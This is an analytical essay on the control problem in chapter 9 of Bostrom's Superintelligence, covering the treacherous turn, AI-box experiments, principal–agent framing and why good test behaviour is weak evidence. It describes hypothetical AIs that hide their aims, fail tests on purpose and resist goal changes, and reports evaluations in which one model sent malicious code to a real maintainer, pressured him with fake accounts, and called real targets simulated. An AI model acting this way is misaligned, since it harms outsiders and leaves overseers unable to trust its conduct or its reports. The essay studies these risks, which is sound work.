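# The control problem as Nick Bostrom states it in chapter 9 of Superintelligence

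## The argument that leads to chapter 9

The control problem is the problem of making sure that a machine far more intelligent than its makers does what they want. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then director of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford, devoted the ninth of the fifteen chapters in *Superintelligence* (2014) to it. By superintelligence he means an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all areas of interest, and in the preface he defines the control problem as "how to control what the superintelligence would do" (p. vii). He adds that people will probably get only one chance to solve it, because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop anyone from replacing it or changing its preferences. In 2014 he thought it somewhat likely that the decisive breakthrough would come this century, but his argument does not depend on that guess.

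The book opens with a fable. Some sparrows, tired from building nests, imagine having an owl to help with the nests, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. Pastus, an elder, proposes that they look for an owl's egg or an abandoned owlet. A one-eyed sparrow called Scronkfinkle objects that they ought to learn how to tame owls first. Pastus answers that finding an egg will be hard enough and that taming can wait, and the flock flies off to search. Two or three birds stay behind to work on taming, which they find very difficult, especially without an owl to practise on. They worry that the others will come back with an egg before they have an answer. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

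Bostrom agrees with Pastus that taming is hard to study without an owl. The disagreement is over whether to find an owl first or work out how to tame one first. A reader could still ask why an owl raised from the egg would be dangerous, and Bostrom answers that question for machines in chapters 4 to 8.

### How one machine could come to dominate

Chapter 4 is about speed. Bostrom calls the passage from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the "takeoff". A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate or medium one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days (pp. 63–64). To judge which is likeliest he uses a simple ratio (p. 65):

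rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Much depends on the "crossover", the point after which the system does most of the work of improving itself. Bostrom has in mind a seed AI, an initial AI that can repeatedly improve its own design. Past the crossover, every gain in its intelligence adds to the effort behind the next gain, and the result may be an intelligence explosion, a rapid rise to superintelligence driven by machines improving machines.

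He illustrates this with a small model. Let *I* stand for the system's power and *c* for a constant outside effort, and suppose that recalcitrance falls as 1/*I*. While outsiders do the work, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*, which is exponential growth; with his numbers, the system's power doubles every 18 months. At the crossover, the system's own effort equals that of the outsiders and adds to it, so d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*. The next doubling then takes 7.5 months, the system is a thousand times more powerful within 17.9 months, and its power goes to infinity at 18 months (p. 76). Physical limits would make the model fail before that. More importantly, the rise to infinity depends on the assumption that recalcitrance falls. If recalcitrance were constant, the same feedback would yield only exponential growth. Bostrom says that nobody yet knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve, and concludes that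 a fast or medium takeoff looks more likely while a slow one remains possible (p. 77).

The speed of a takeoff matters because it determines how far ahead the leader gets. A decisive strategic advantage, the subject of chapter 5, is a lead large enough for one agent or project to dominate the world. Bostrom finds that in six technology races between the great powers in the twentieth century, from the fission bomb to the multiple-warhead missile, the second country trailed the first by about one to 60 months (p. 80). If a takeoff lasts days, a project with a lead of a few months finishes before the second begins, whereas several projects go through a decades-long takeoff at the same time.

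The medium case is harder, and Bostrom works through an example (pp. 82–83). A takeoff takes nine months to reach the crossover and three more to reach strong superintelligence, and one project starts six months before its nearest rival. The two takeoffs overlap, but the leader finishes three months before the rival reaches the crossover. Bostrom calls this kind of scenario a serious possibility. By the end of chapter 6 he is more confident, and writes that one project will likely hold a decisive strategic advantage after a fast *or* medium takeoff (p. 104). The example does not really support "likely", since it shows only that one project could gain such an advantage even when takeoffs overlap.

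In chapter 6 he asks what a superintelligence could do with such a lead. He lists six kinds of task at which it might excel: amplifying its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production (p. 94). An AI that began with only some of these skills could use them to acquire the others. A project that controls the first superintelligence would have great power, but the machine would hold that power more directly and might assert itself against the project as well as against everyone else, a point he marks as being of the highest importance (p. 95). A single unified machine need not share the caution, internal rivalry or fear of the consequences that might hold back a human group in the same position (pp. 88–89).

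### What such a machine would want

The argument so far concerns only ability. In chapter 7, which is about motives, Bostrom defends two theses that *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) had already put forward in nearly the same words.

According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal (p. 107). A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, as opposed to an instrumental goal, which it wants as a means. For example, a superintelligence could care only about counting the grains of sand on one island. Bostrom admits small exceptions. A system with very little intelligence may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that could rewrite itself and strongly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

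Bostrom rejects the obvious objection that a truly intelligent being would see what is right and act on it. By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. Even if there are moral facts, and anyone who fully grasps them feels moved to act on them, a machine could be a superb planner and lack whatever further faculty that grasp requires (p. 280). This argument seems strong to me in one respect, because nobody has to settle the nature of morality to accept it.

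(Correction: the last sentence above came out garbled. It should read: "The reply has one clear strength: nobody has to settle the nature of morality to accept it.")

Orthogonality is a claim about what is possible, so it is little help in predicting which goals a real project would produce. Bostrom relies on a separate, practical claim for that prediction. It is much easier to write a program that measures how many digits of pi a computer has stored than one that measures human flourishing or justice, so programmers in a hurry to get their seed AI working would tend to pick a simple, meaningless goal (p. 107). The argument for catastrophe depends on this claim at least as much as on orthogonality.

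The instrumental convergence thesis is about means. Some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Bostrom credits the researcher Stephen Omohundro with the pioneering papers on the idea (p. 280), and discusses five such goals (pp. 109–114):

- Self-preservation: an agent that wants something in the future can usually do more to bring it about if it still exists then.
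- Goal-content integrity: its present goals have a better chance if its future self still holds them, so it has a reason to prevent changes to them.
- Cognitive enhancement: better reasoning leads to better decisions, whatever the decisions are for.
- Technological perfection: better technology turns the same inputs into more of what the agent values.
- Resource acquisition: with mature technology, matter and energy can serve nearly any purpose. Even an agent that cared only about one small region of space could use distant resources to defend it.

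These tendencies have exceptions. An agent might change its final goals to make its promises credible to others (p. 110), and rivals of equal power would complicate its reasons for expanding (p. 114). The second tendency, to preserve one's final goals, matters most for the control problem because it gives a machine with the wrong goals a reason to resist correction.

### Catastrophe as the default

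Early in chapter 8, Bostrom combines his earlier claims into one argument (pp. 115–116). The first superintelligence may gain a decisive strategic advantage and so be able to shape the future. Without a special effort by its makers, it may have a simple final goal that does not include human welfare. Such a goal would still give it reasons to gather resources without limit and to remove threats. Human beings might be threats, they consist of usable atoms, and they depend on local resources that the machine could put to other uses. The outcome could therefore easily be human extinction.

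Bostrom's hedges in that argument are worth keeping. He first calls existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or the permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential, "a plausible default outcome" (p. 115). "Default" means what happens if nobody makes a special effort to prevent it, so the claim is conditional and gives no probability. He also grants that the reasoning has "loose ends" (p. 116), since he has not yet examined whether a project could keep its machine from gaining a decisive strategic advantage or give it acceptable final goals. At the start of chapter 9, he drops "plausible" and uses an "if" instead (p. 127).

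Bostrom concedes that it sounds incredible that anyone would release such a machine without strong grounds for trusting it. His first answer to this objection is the treacherous turn, in which an AI cooperates while weak and turns against its makers once it is strong enough to succeed (pp. 116–119).

One route to the treacherous turn is deliberate concealment. Suppose the developers keep an AI in a closed test environment and plan to release it if it behaves well. Both a friendly AI and an unfriendly one that understood its situation would behave well, because good behaviour would get them released. The unfriendly AI might also fail difficult tests on purpose to hide how capable it had become (p. 117). Even if it didn't care about its own survival, it might malfunction in some reassuring way so that the engineers trusted the next system more, if it expected them to give that system similar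 goals (p. 119). Bostrom notes that the developers might catch the AI when it first realizes that it should hide its thoughts, because it would not yet have hidden that realization (p. 282).

The other route requires no hidden plan at the outset. Developers give an AI the final goal of making the project's sponsor happy. At first the AI can do this only in the intended way, by answering questions helpfully, showing a delightful personality and making money. As it grows more capable, it pleases the sponsor more. Then it becomes clever enough to see that putting electrodes in the pleasure centres of the sponsor's brain would achieve the goal more fully and more reliably (p. 119). It does so if it is already strong enough, and otherwise may conceal the idea until it is. Its earlier good conduct was sincere, so a search for bad intentions in the early system would have found nothing. Chapter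 9 depends on the point that either route weakens the evidence from good behaviour in testing.

### Two ways a goal can go wrong

The electrodes are a case of perverse instantiation, in which a superintelligence satisfies the criteria of its final goal in a way that violates the intentions of the people who defined it. Bostrom's simplest example is the goal "Make us smile", which a machine could achieve by paralysing human facial muscles into permanent smiles. If the goal ruled out direct interference with the muscles, the machine could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them (p. 120).

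Bostrom agrees that a superintelligence might know that nobody meant this. But its goal is to make people smile, and the programmers did not give it the goal of doing what they meant. It would care about their intentions only as a means, for instance to pretend to share them until it was safe to stop (p. 121). This argument is sound for a machine whose makers fix its goal in a crude form before it can understand their intentions. It leaves open whether they could make those intentions the goal, an idea Bostrom postpones to chapter 13.

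In infrastructure profusion, an agent turns large parts of the reachable universe into equipment for some goal and destroys humanity's prospects as a side effect. In Bostrom's example, an AI with the final goal of evaluating the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture in mathematics, converts the Solar System into computing hardware, including the atoms of the people who wanted the answer (p. 123). *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's AI model Claude, found a proof of the conjecture in November 2026. The proof does not undermine the example, which concerns an agent with a decisive strategic advantage and no other final goal.

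A modest target does not obviously help. A machine that reasons by probabilities and is asked to make exactly one million paperclips can never be certain that it has made them. It could recount them, inspect each one again, and build more computers to look for mistakes, since each step slightly raises the chance of success and sacrifices nothing the machine values (pp. 123–124). Bostrom claims that people convince themselves they have found a safe goal far more easily than they find one, not that every goal must fail like this. A failure of this kind allows no second attempt, so it can happen at most once (p. 120).

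### The question that opens chapter 9

Bostrom begins chapter 9 by looking for countermeasures. He asks whether a "controlled detonation" is possible (p. 127), that is, whether people could arrange the starting conditions of an intelligence explosion so that it led to the result they wanted, or at least to a broadly acceptable one.

In chapter 9, Bostrom relies on premises he argued for earlier in the book. He assumes that a project might succeed in building a superintelligence, and that the first one might gain a decisive strategic advantage before anyone could correct it. He also relies on the claims from chapter 7 that high intelligence does not guarantee good final goals, and that an agent with bad goals would have reasons to protect them and to gather resources. He takes the idea of the treacherous turn from chapter 8.

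## Earlier statements by Yudkowsky and Bostrom

Much of chapter 9 predates the book. Bostrom had already written about several of its ideas, and others come from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI theorist who in 2000 co-founded the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Bostrom adopted some of Yudkowsky's ideas almost unchanged but differed from him on the use of restraints.

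### Goals before restraints

Friendly AI is Yudkowsky's term for an AI designed to be benevolent and to stay so as it improves itself. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky requires any solution to keep working however far the AI advances beyond human level. That excludes any method that depends on the AI having limited intelligence or believing something false. He also thinks it prudent to assume that nobody can constrain such a machine by force, which leaves the design of its goal system as the way to keep it benevolent.

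Yudkowsky calls the usual alternative the "adversarial attitude", in which people worry that an AI will rebel as a human might, and pile up safeguards against events that could happen only long after the AI had started to go wrong. He writes, "If the AI stops wanting to be Friendly, you've already lost". He partly blames old stories about genies and golems for this attitude. A person who decides to cross a street doesn't worry about ending up paving it over, because the wish comes with the context that gives it meaning. Yudkowsky wants programmers to build that context into the AI so that it forms the same wishes they would, which he calls "unity of will".

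Yudkowsky jokes that a programmer who thinks of "controlling" the AI loses their licence, but he still allows safeguards. A programming error, or radiation flipping a bit in the computer's memory, might turn a Friendly AI into something it would itself have considered unfriendly, so it should be willing to help build protections.

This kind of cooperation is useful only if the programmers have already mostly succeeded. If they have built something other than what they intended, they can infer little from its agreement to the safeguards. Bostrom starts chapter 9 without assuming success, so he has to consider restraints that would hold against a machine that doesn't cooperate.

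Bostrom's Riemann hypothesis example also appears in the 2001 text, where an imagined sceptic raises it. Yudkowsky draws a more hopeful conclusion from it. He argues that because everyone who hears the story recognizes the outcome as unfriendly, an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement might need no compromises in its design. The two uses are compatible if "understood" includes caring about the judgement, but getting an AI to care is the hard part.

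### The 2003 paper and the gatekeeper

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), Bostrom took a position close to Yudkowsky's. He argued that the best way to make a superintelligence beneficial was to give it philanthropic values, with friendliness as its top goal, and he cited *Creating Friendly AI* for the idea. He wanted at least all humans, and probably many other sentient creatures, to get a significant share of the benefits. His example of failure was a superintelligence whose top goal is to make paperclips, and which turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

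Superintelligence keeps the paperclip example and an argument about the stability of goals, but changes the argument's emphasis. In 2003 Bostrom used the argument mainly to reassure. He reasoned that a superintelligence that starts out friendly will not deliberately get rid of its friendliness, just as someone who really cares about you does not choose to become a person who wants to hurt you. In 2014 he calls the same reasoning goal-content integrity and uses it mainly to explain why a machine with the wrong goals would resist correction.

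Bostrom's advice on timing changed too. The 2003 paper ends by recommending that superintelligence be developed "with great care, as soon as possible", because it could protect people from other dangers such as weapons based on nanotechnology. In chapter 14 of the book, he still sees an advantage in superintelligence arriving before such technologies, but he also sees a reason to want it later, since that would leave more time to work on the control problem.

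Bostrom's 2003 paper discusses confinement only briefly. It says that a "fettered superintelligence" on an isolated computer, with only a text interface, might persuade its handlers to release it, and cites "some preliminary experimental evidence". This evidence was the AI-box experiment, which Yudkowsky ran twice in 2002, and both times the gatekeeper let him out. Yudkowsky played the AI and talked by text with another person, the gatekeeper, for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could decide beforehand to refuse whatever happened, and would receive $10 in the first game or $20 in the second for keeping him in. By his own account, Yudkowsky offered no real-world payments or threats, and tricking the gatekeeper into typing the right words by accident would not have counted. Both players kept the conversation secret.

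In *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008), Yudkowsky describes three further games, which he played after people began offering stakes of thousands of dollars. He won the first, lost the next two and stopped, partly because he disliked how he behaved when he was losing. His total was therefore three wins in five games, the figure Bostrom gives in the book (ch. 9, note 6).

Five games with one persuader and secret transcripts cannot establish a success rate, and Yudkowsky called the results anecdotal. They are evidence against the narrow claim that nobody could talk a person out of a firm decision to say no. If a human can sometimes do it in an evening, a box that depends on a human gatekeeper looks weak against a far better persuader. The persuader's two losses are little reassurance, since a human was playing the machine. Bostrom concludes that the gatekeeper is a weak point in a box, but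 not that boxes are useless.

### Why good behaviour is weak evidence

Bostrom credits Yudkowsky with the point that controls that work in one context can fail when the context changes (ch. 8, note 4). Yudkowsky (2008) made this point in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, a chapter in the collection *Global Catastrophic Risks*, while criticizing a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard. In 2001, Hibbard had suggested that simple machines learn to recognize human happiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build the result into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values.

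Yudkowsky compares this with a story about the US Army, which he warns may be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs, half of them showing camouflaged tanks, and it then classified another 100 perfectly. In the army's own tests it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, and the network had learned to recognize the weather.

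An AI trained on smiles could go wrong in a similar way, with much worse consequences. While it is weak, it can produce smiles only by doing the useful things people ask of it. Once it is superintelligent and can manufacture things itself, it may be able to meet the same criterion by filling the galaxy with tiny smiling faces. By then its programmers cannot change it without its consent. The AI has pursued the same goal all along, but the tests never included a situation where that goal leads to disaster.

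In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) responded to a draft of Yudkowsky's chapter. He objected that Yudkowsky had confused reinforcement learning, a general framework for separating an AI's motives from its means, with one particular kind of neural network. By then Hibbard had also revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would keep correcting the machine's idea of happiness. The revision is a fair answer to the tank story, in which learning stops before the system goes into use. It seems less effective against a machine that could also manufacture the expressions of agreement. Yudkowsky considers a similar case, in which an AI maximizes its programmers' satisfaction with its code by rewriting their brains. Bostrom's example of electrodes in a sponsor's pleasure centres works the same way.

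Deliberate concealment, the other route to the treacherous turn, also appeared in print before the book. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010) warns that unsafe AIs "might actively mimic safe benevolence until they became powerful", because being destroyed would stop them from working toward their goals. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom wrote that an agent that cooperates only because cooperation serves its goals would change its behaviour at once if cooperation stopped serving them.

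Both mechanisms had been described by 2010. Bostrom grouped them under one name and worked out what they mean for a project that plans to release its AI after a period of good behaviour. He also added variations, such as an AI that fails tests on purpose.

In their chapter *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom and Yudkowsky observe that the programmers of the chess computer Deep Blue could not predict its individual moves. If they could have, it would have played no better than they did. They could be confident only that it was searching for moves that led to a win. Bostrom and Yudkowsky conclude that engineers must verify what a general AI is trying to do, because it will act in situations nobody has foreseen and they cannot check its behaviour in every context. The chapter gives no procedure for doing this.

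### Letting the machine work out the goal

If people cannot write down everything they value, they might ask the machine to find out. Bostrom briefly suggested in 2003 that a superintelligence could estimate how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time, with better memory and greater intelligence. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) developed a similar idea into a proposal for what a Friendly AI should do.

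Yudkowsky begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, although the diamond is in box B. Giving Fred box A respects his decision but not his "volition", which is what he would choose if he knew the facts. Yudkowsky extends this idea to humanity. He proposes that the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had matured together. It should then act where the resulting wishes agree.

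Yudkowsky uses three rough measures to say when the AI should hold back. "Spread" is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is, "muddle" is how far it contradicts itself, and "distance" is how hard the wish would be to explain to the person as they are now. In measuring agreement, a strong, clear preference held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent. Steering people into a specific future requires more agreement than preventing a specific disaster. If the wishes turn out too chaotic to extrapolate, the AI should leave the question open and call a programmer, or shut down.

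Yudkowsky admits that the measures are makeshift. His proposal describes a target in some detail but leaves open how to compute it, and at the centre of the procedure he writes only that the AI does "something complicated". He lists three problems that a Friendly AI project must solve. He considers keeping a goal stable while the AI rewrites itself the easiest in theory, choosing the target harder, and designing a framework for a goal that would not automatically wipe out humanity the hardest.

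Bostrom keeps the proposal and treats it in chapter 13 as the leading example of a wider approach he calls indirect normativity. He compares it there with alternatives, including an instruction to do whatever is morally right. He treats the choice of a value separately from the task of getting it into the machine, which is the subject of chapter 12. He calls that task the "value-loading problem", a term he had already used in a footnote to *The Superintelligent Will* that refers readers to work by Yudkowsky and the researcher Daniel Dewey.

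### Oracles and constraints

*The Superintelligent Will* supplied premises for the control problem but no methods for solving it. The closest forerunner on methods among Bostrom's own papers is *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which he wrote with Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, two colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute. The three analyse and criticize ways of controlling an "Oracle AI", a system that acts on the world only by answering questions. They think it might be safer than an unrestricted AI, though still dangerous.

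Yudkowsky had been more skeptical of oracles. In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), he argued that a powerful optimizer without human values is frightening "even if it only 'wants to answer questions'". The disagreement is partly about what counts as progress. An oracle that is only less dangerous than the alternatives fails Yudkowsky's standard, but it may still be worth considering for a project that has to choose among imperfect designs. Bostrom writes chapter 9 for such a project, and he considers superintelligence in general rather than only question-answering systems.

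The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a classification similar to Bostrom's in *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis* (2010). He distinguishes internal constraints, which concern the AI's make-up, from external constraints, which concern its relation to people. The main external constraint is to run the AI inside a simulated world from which nothing can leak out. Chalmers doubts that this could work perfectly, because an AI is useless unless people can at least observe it, and observing it lets information out.

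Bostrom divides control methods into capability control, which limits what a superintelligence can do, and motivation selection, which shapes what it wants. Confinement is an external constraint for Chalmers and capability control for Bostrom, while the choice of values is an internal constraint for Chalmers and motivation selection for Bostrom. They differ on deliberately limiting a machine's intellectual abilities, which Chalmers counts as internal because it is a fact about how the AI is built, and Bostrom counts as capability control. Bostrom's division is more useful for his purpose, because it separates methods that could restrain a hostile machine from methods that aim to prevent the hostility.

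### The phrase and the change of framing

Bostrom defines the control problem in the preface to *Superintelligence* without crediting anyone for the phrase. The phrase does not appear in the text of his 2003 paper, in *The Superintelligent Will*, or in the Singularity Institute's 2010 paper, but this does not show that he coined it. Engineers had long spoken of "control problems" with ordinary machines, and it is unclear who first applied the phrase to superintelligence.

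The change of name from "Friendly AI" to "the control problem" also shifted the question from the kind of machine someone might build to the difficulty between a principal, who wants something done, and an agent, who does it. A project acting as the principal can use any measure that lowers its risk, including measures that Yudkowsky's 2001 condition excludes because a sufficiently advanced AI would defeat them. Bostrom accepts most of Yudkowsky's reason for distrusting these measures. He calls capability control "at best, a temporary and auxiliary measure" (p. 185), but a temporary measure may be valuable while developers are still finding out whether they have given the machine the right goals.

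The newer framing is also more neutral about whose goals the superintelligence serves. A brutal project whose superintelligence served it faithfully would have solved its control problem, but the system would not be Friendly in Yudkowsky's sense. In 2003 Bostrom treated this outcome as a failure in its own right and warned against building a superintelligence to serve only its designers or whoever commissioned it. In the book he still objects to it, but he makes that argument in the later chapters on which values to choose and how competing projects should behave.

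## The two agency problems, and why testing does not settle the second

In economics, a principal–agent problem arises when one party, the principal, appoints another, the agent, to act on its behalf and cannot be sure that the agent will do so. *The Linguistic Blind Spot of Value-Aligned Agency, Natural and Artificial* (LaCroix, 2022) sets out the standard analysis, in which a conflict of interests causes this problem only when the principal does not know everything the agent knows and does. With that knowledge, the principal could write a contract that led even a selfish agent to act as the principal would have acted.

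Sometimes the agent has hidden knowledge, as when a mechanic knows which parts a car needs and the owner doesn't. Sometimes the agent takes hidden action, as when a chief executive runs a company day to day out of the shareholders' sight. In other cases both parties know what happened, but no outsider, such as a court, can verify it. The usual remedies are inspections, audits, and pay that depends on results. They work only if the principal can eventually find out enough about what the agent did and somebody can enforce the penalty.

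### Exhibit 1

Bostrom opens with a sponsor who pays for a project to build a superintelligence, and asks how the sponsor can ensure that the result serves the sponsor's goals (p. 127). He divides the question into two agency problems and compares them in a small panel, Exhibit 1 (p. 128), which comes to this:

| | First principal–agent problem | Second principal–agent problem |
|---|---|---|
| Who faces whom | Humans face humans: a sponsor relies on developers | Humans face a superintelligence: a project relies on the system it has built |
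| Phase | Mainly development | Mainly operation, but also development |
| Techniques | Standard management techniques apply | New techniques are needed |

The sponsor in the first problem, who could be anyone from a single person to humanity as a whole, worries that the scientists and programmers will pursue their own aims. Techniques for this problem already exist, and Bostrom suggests background checks on key staff, a good version-control system (software that records every change to the code), and several independent monitors and auditors. These safeguards require more staff and make staff harder to choose, and close supervision discourages creativity and independent criticism, so the work may slow down. A project that believes it is in a close race for a winner-takes-all prize may therefore skimp on them.

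The problem can also recur at every level of an organization. In note 2 Bostrom imagines voters who want their country to build a particular kind of superintelligence. They have to trust a candidate to keep her promise. She has to trust a government department, which may follow the letter of her instructions but not the spirit, and the department has to trust the scientists it contracts. A laboratory director worries that a technician will slip something into the design, and imagines a Professor T. R. Eason logging in at night to change the seed AI's goal from serving humanity to serving T. R. Eason.

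Eason's plan in Bostrom's joke works only if the machine reliably pursues whatever goal its code specifies. The better a project gets at controlling its machine, the more a disloyal insider can gain by changing the goal. Progress on the second agency problem therefore makes the first more serious, though Bostrom doesn't draw this conclusion.

Bostrom uses the name "the control problem" in two senses. In the main text he says that "this control problem" has two parts, and it includes both agency problems. In Exhibit 1 he uses the name only for the second. The narrow sense better fits the preface's definition, how to control what the superintelligence would do, and most of the rest of chapter 9, which is about methods for controlling the machine. The difference matters in Eason's case. His superintelligence does exactly what he wants, so he has solved the control problem in the narrow sense,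 but the answer to the sponsor's original question is the worst possible one.

Even in the wide sense, the control problem extends no further than the sponsor's interests. In the second problem, the principal is the project and the harm to avoid is harm to the project's interests, so a solution need not benefit humanity.

### What economics can contribute

If the second problem is a principal–agent problem, the economic literature on such problems might predict how bad it will be. The economist Robin Hanson argued in 2019 that this literature gives no reason to expect disaster merely because an agent is much smarter than its principal. In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson found that its models rarely deal with agents who are more capable than their principals, rather than just better informed, and typically assume enforceable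 contracts. The literature therefore gives little support to the fear of a catastrophe, but does not conflict with it.

Hanson could fairly reply that a gap in the literature is not evidence of danger, and that people who predict a catastrophe still have to argue for it. Bostrom makes that argument in chapters 5 to 8, and he borrows little from economics beyond the description of the problem.

The analogy fails where it assumes that contracts can be enforced. This failure also limits LaCroix's conclusion that agency problems are fundamentally problems of information. Suppose a project could read its machine's goals perfectly and saw that they were hostile. The project could use this knowledge to shut the machine down before it gained a decisive strategic advantage, but the knowledge would be useless afterwards, because no court or army could enforce anything against the machine.

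### The argument against relying on behaviour

Engineers usually learn whether a technology is safe by testing it in a laboratory, running small field trials, and then releasing it gradually, ready to stop if something goes wrong. Bostrom argues that this approach fails for superintelligence (pp. 128–129). His brief argument relies on the treacherous turn from chapter 8. A record of good behaviour supports release only to the extent that an unsafe AI would probably have behaved worse. But an AI heading for a treacherous turn would behave much the same as a safe one, whether it is hiding its aims or sincerely pursuing a goal that does no harm while it is weak, so the project cannot tell from the record which kind it has.

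In note 3, Bostrom allows testing as one auxiliary part of a larger set of safety measures. His reason is that an AI that misbehaves during development clearly has something wrong with it, though an AI that behaves well may have something wrong with it too.

Some arithmetic makes the asymmetry clearer. The numbers are only an illustration and do not come from Bostrom. Suppose a project thinks there is a 0.5 chance that its AI is safe, that a safe AI always passes a certain test, and that an unsafe one passes with probability *q*. After a pass, Bayes' rule gives

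P(safe | pass) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5*q*)

If unsafe AIs pass 10% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the AI is safe from 0.5 to 0.91. If unsafe AIs always pass, the project learns nothing from a pass, and the probability stays at 0.5. A failure would show that the AI was unsafe, since by assumption safe AIs never fail.

More tests do not necessarily help. If *q* is 10% and the tests are independent, a second pass would raise the probability that the AI is safe to 0.99. But suppose that one unsafe AI in five recognizes every test and passes it, while the other four eventually fail. Then, however many tests the project runs, the probability of safety can never rise above 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.1), or about 0.83, because testing never rules out the unsafe AIs that recognize the tests.

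That example also suggests that Bostrom goes slightly too far when he calls the behavioural approach "unavailing" (p. 129). Going from 0.5 to 0.83 is progress, but it is nowhere near enough for an irreversible decision, and the AIs that remain are the most dangerous ones.

### What tests of recent models found

In 2014, the idea that an AI might behave well only to pass its tests was a prediction about machines that did not yet exist. Evaluators now face a milder version of this problem, because current AI models often recognize that they are being tested.

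In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and its cyber safeguards off. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations in nine of 43 runs. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) describes the most serious run. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer into accepting it, but nobody was harmed.

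For AISI's technical report, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the incident in simulation. They restarted the model from a summary of its earlier work, which they edited to include up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. With all 16 included, Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run. Yet when the researchers asked it directly, it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, so a project cannot replace behavioural tests with an interview. When they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", the attack still went ahead in three of 25 runs.

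The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider. Mythos 5 did so in 60% of runs and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 32%. The rate was far lower for Anthropic's newer models, at 1% for Opus 5, 0.3% for Mythos 5.1 and zero for Opus 5.5. Someone who saw only these figures would conclude that Anthropic had largely fixed the problem.

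Alignment (whether a model acts as its makers intend) may have improved. But Mythos 5 considered in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test in only 2% of runs, and the newer Anthropic models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better alignment and how much from recognizing the test. In the arithmetic above, recognition raises *q*, so a clean score is weaker evidence when the model suspects a test.

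A clean score can also mislead if a model stopped only because the attack was difficult. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 also never tried to deliver malicious code, but its stated reasons for stopping were mostly practical obstacles, so it might well behave differently where an attack was easier. UK AISI had already warned in 2025 that sophisticated models might attempt sabotage only when confident of success, and that its methods at the time might not catch this.

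The results also complicate the other half of Bostrom's asymmetry, because bad behaviour in a test is not quite as clear a signal as note 3 implies. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, which was true, so its 32% may overstate what it would do to real people. AISI still recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model says that it is in a simulation. The July incident is a good reason to do so, because Mythos 5 also described its targets there as simulated when they were real.

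None of this is a treacherous turn. The researchers think Mythos 5 was probably driven to complete its assigned task and explained away the evidence that stood in the way. They found no long-term plan against its makers. The experiments support the more modest claim that a good test record can have several causes, which evaluators cannot yet reliably tell apart.

Developers have begun to argue for safety on broader grounds than test results. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concludes that severe and pervasive hidden misalignment is very unlikely in the models it covers. It draws on an assessment of the models, experience with earlier models and with deliberately adversarial training, and an analysis of how the company trained these models. This is close to the role Bostrom gives testing in note 3. The company lists as one limitation that models may recognize evaluations more often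 than it believes.

METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, was less satisfied. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal version of the report. If they are right, the reassurance weakens as the models become more capable, and Bostrom would expect it not to last.

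### Does the problem begin only with superintelligence?

LaCroix says that the second principal–agent problem arises only with a superintelligent system. He reads Exhibit 1 correctly, because Bostrom names a superintelligence as one of the two parties. LaCroix distinguishes this problem from value alignment, the problem of getting an AI's objectives to match people's, which he says arises even in narrow systems.

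The claim is less convincing as an account of where the difficulty starts. In the AISI incident, a project relied on a system it was operating, the system acted against the project's intentions, and the project could not settle the matter by watching it or asking it questions. But AISI remained in charge. It could stop the runs, strengthen the barriers around its tests and study the transcripts for months, and ordinary security still worked. The second agency problem seems to come in degrees, and the change at superintelligence is that the principal may lose the ability to recover from a mistake.

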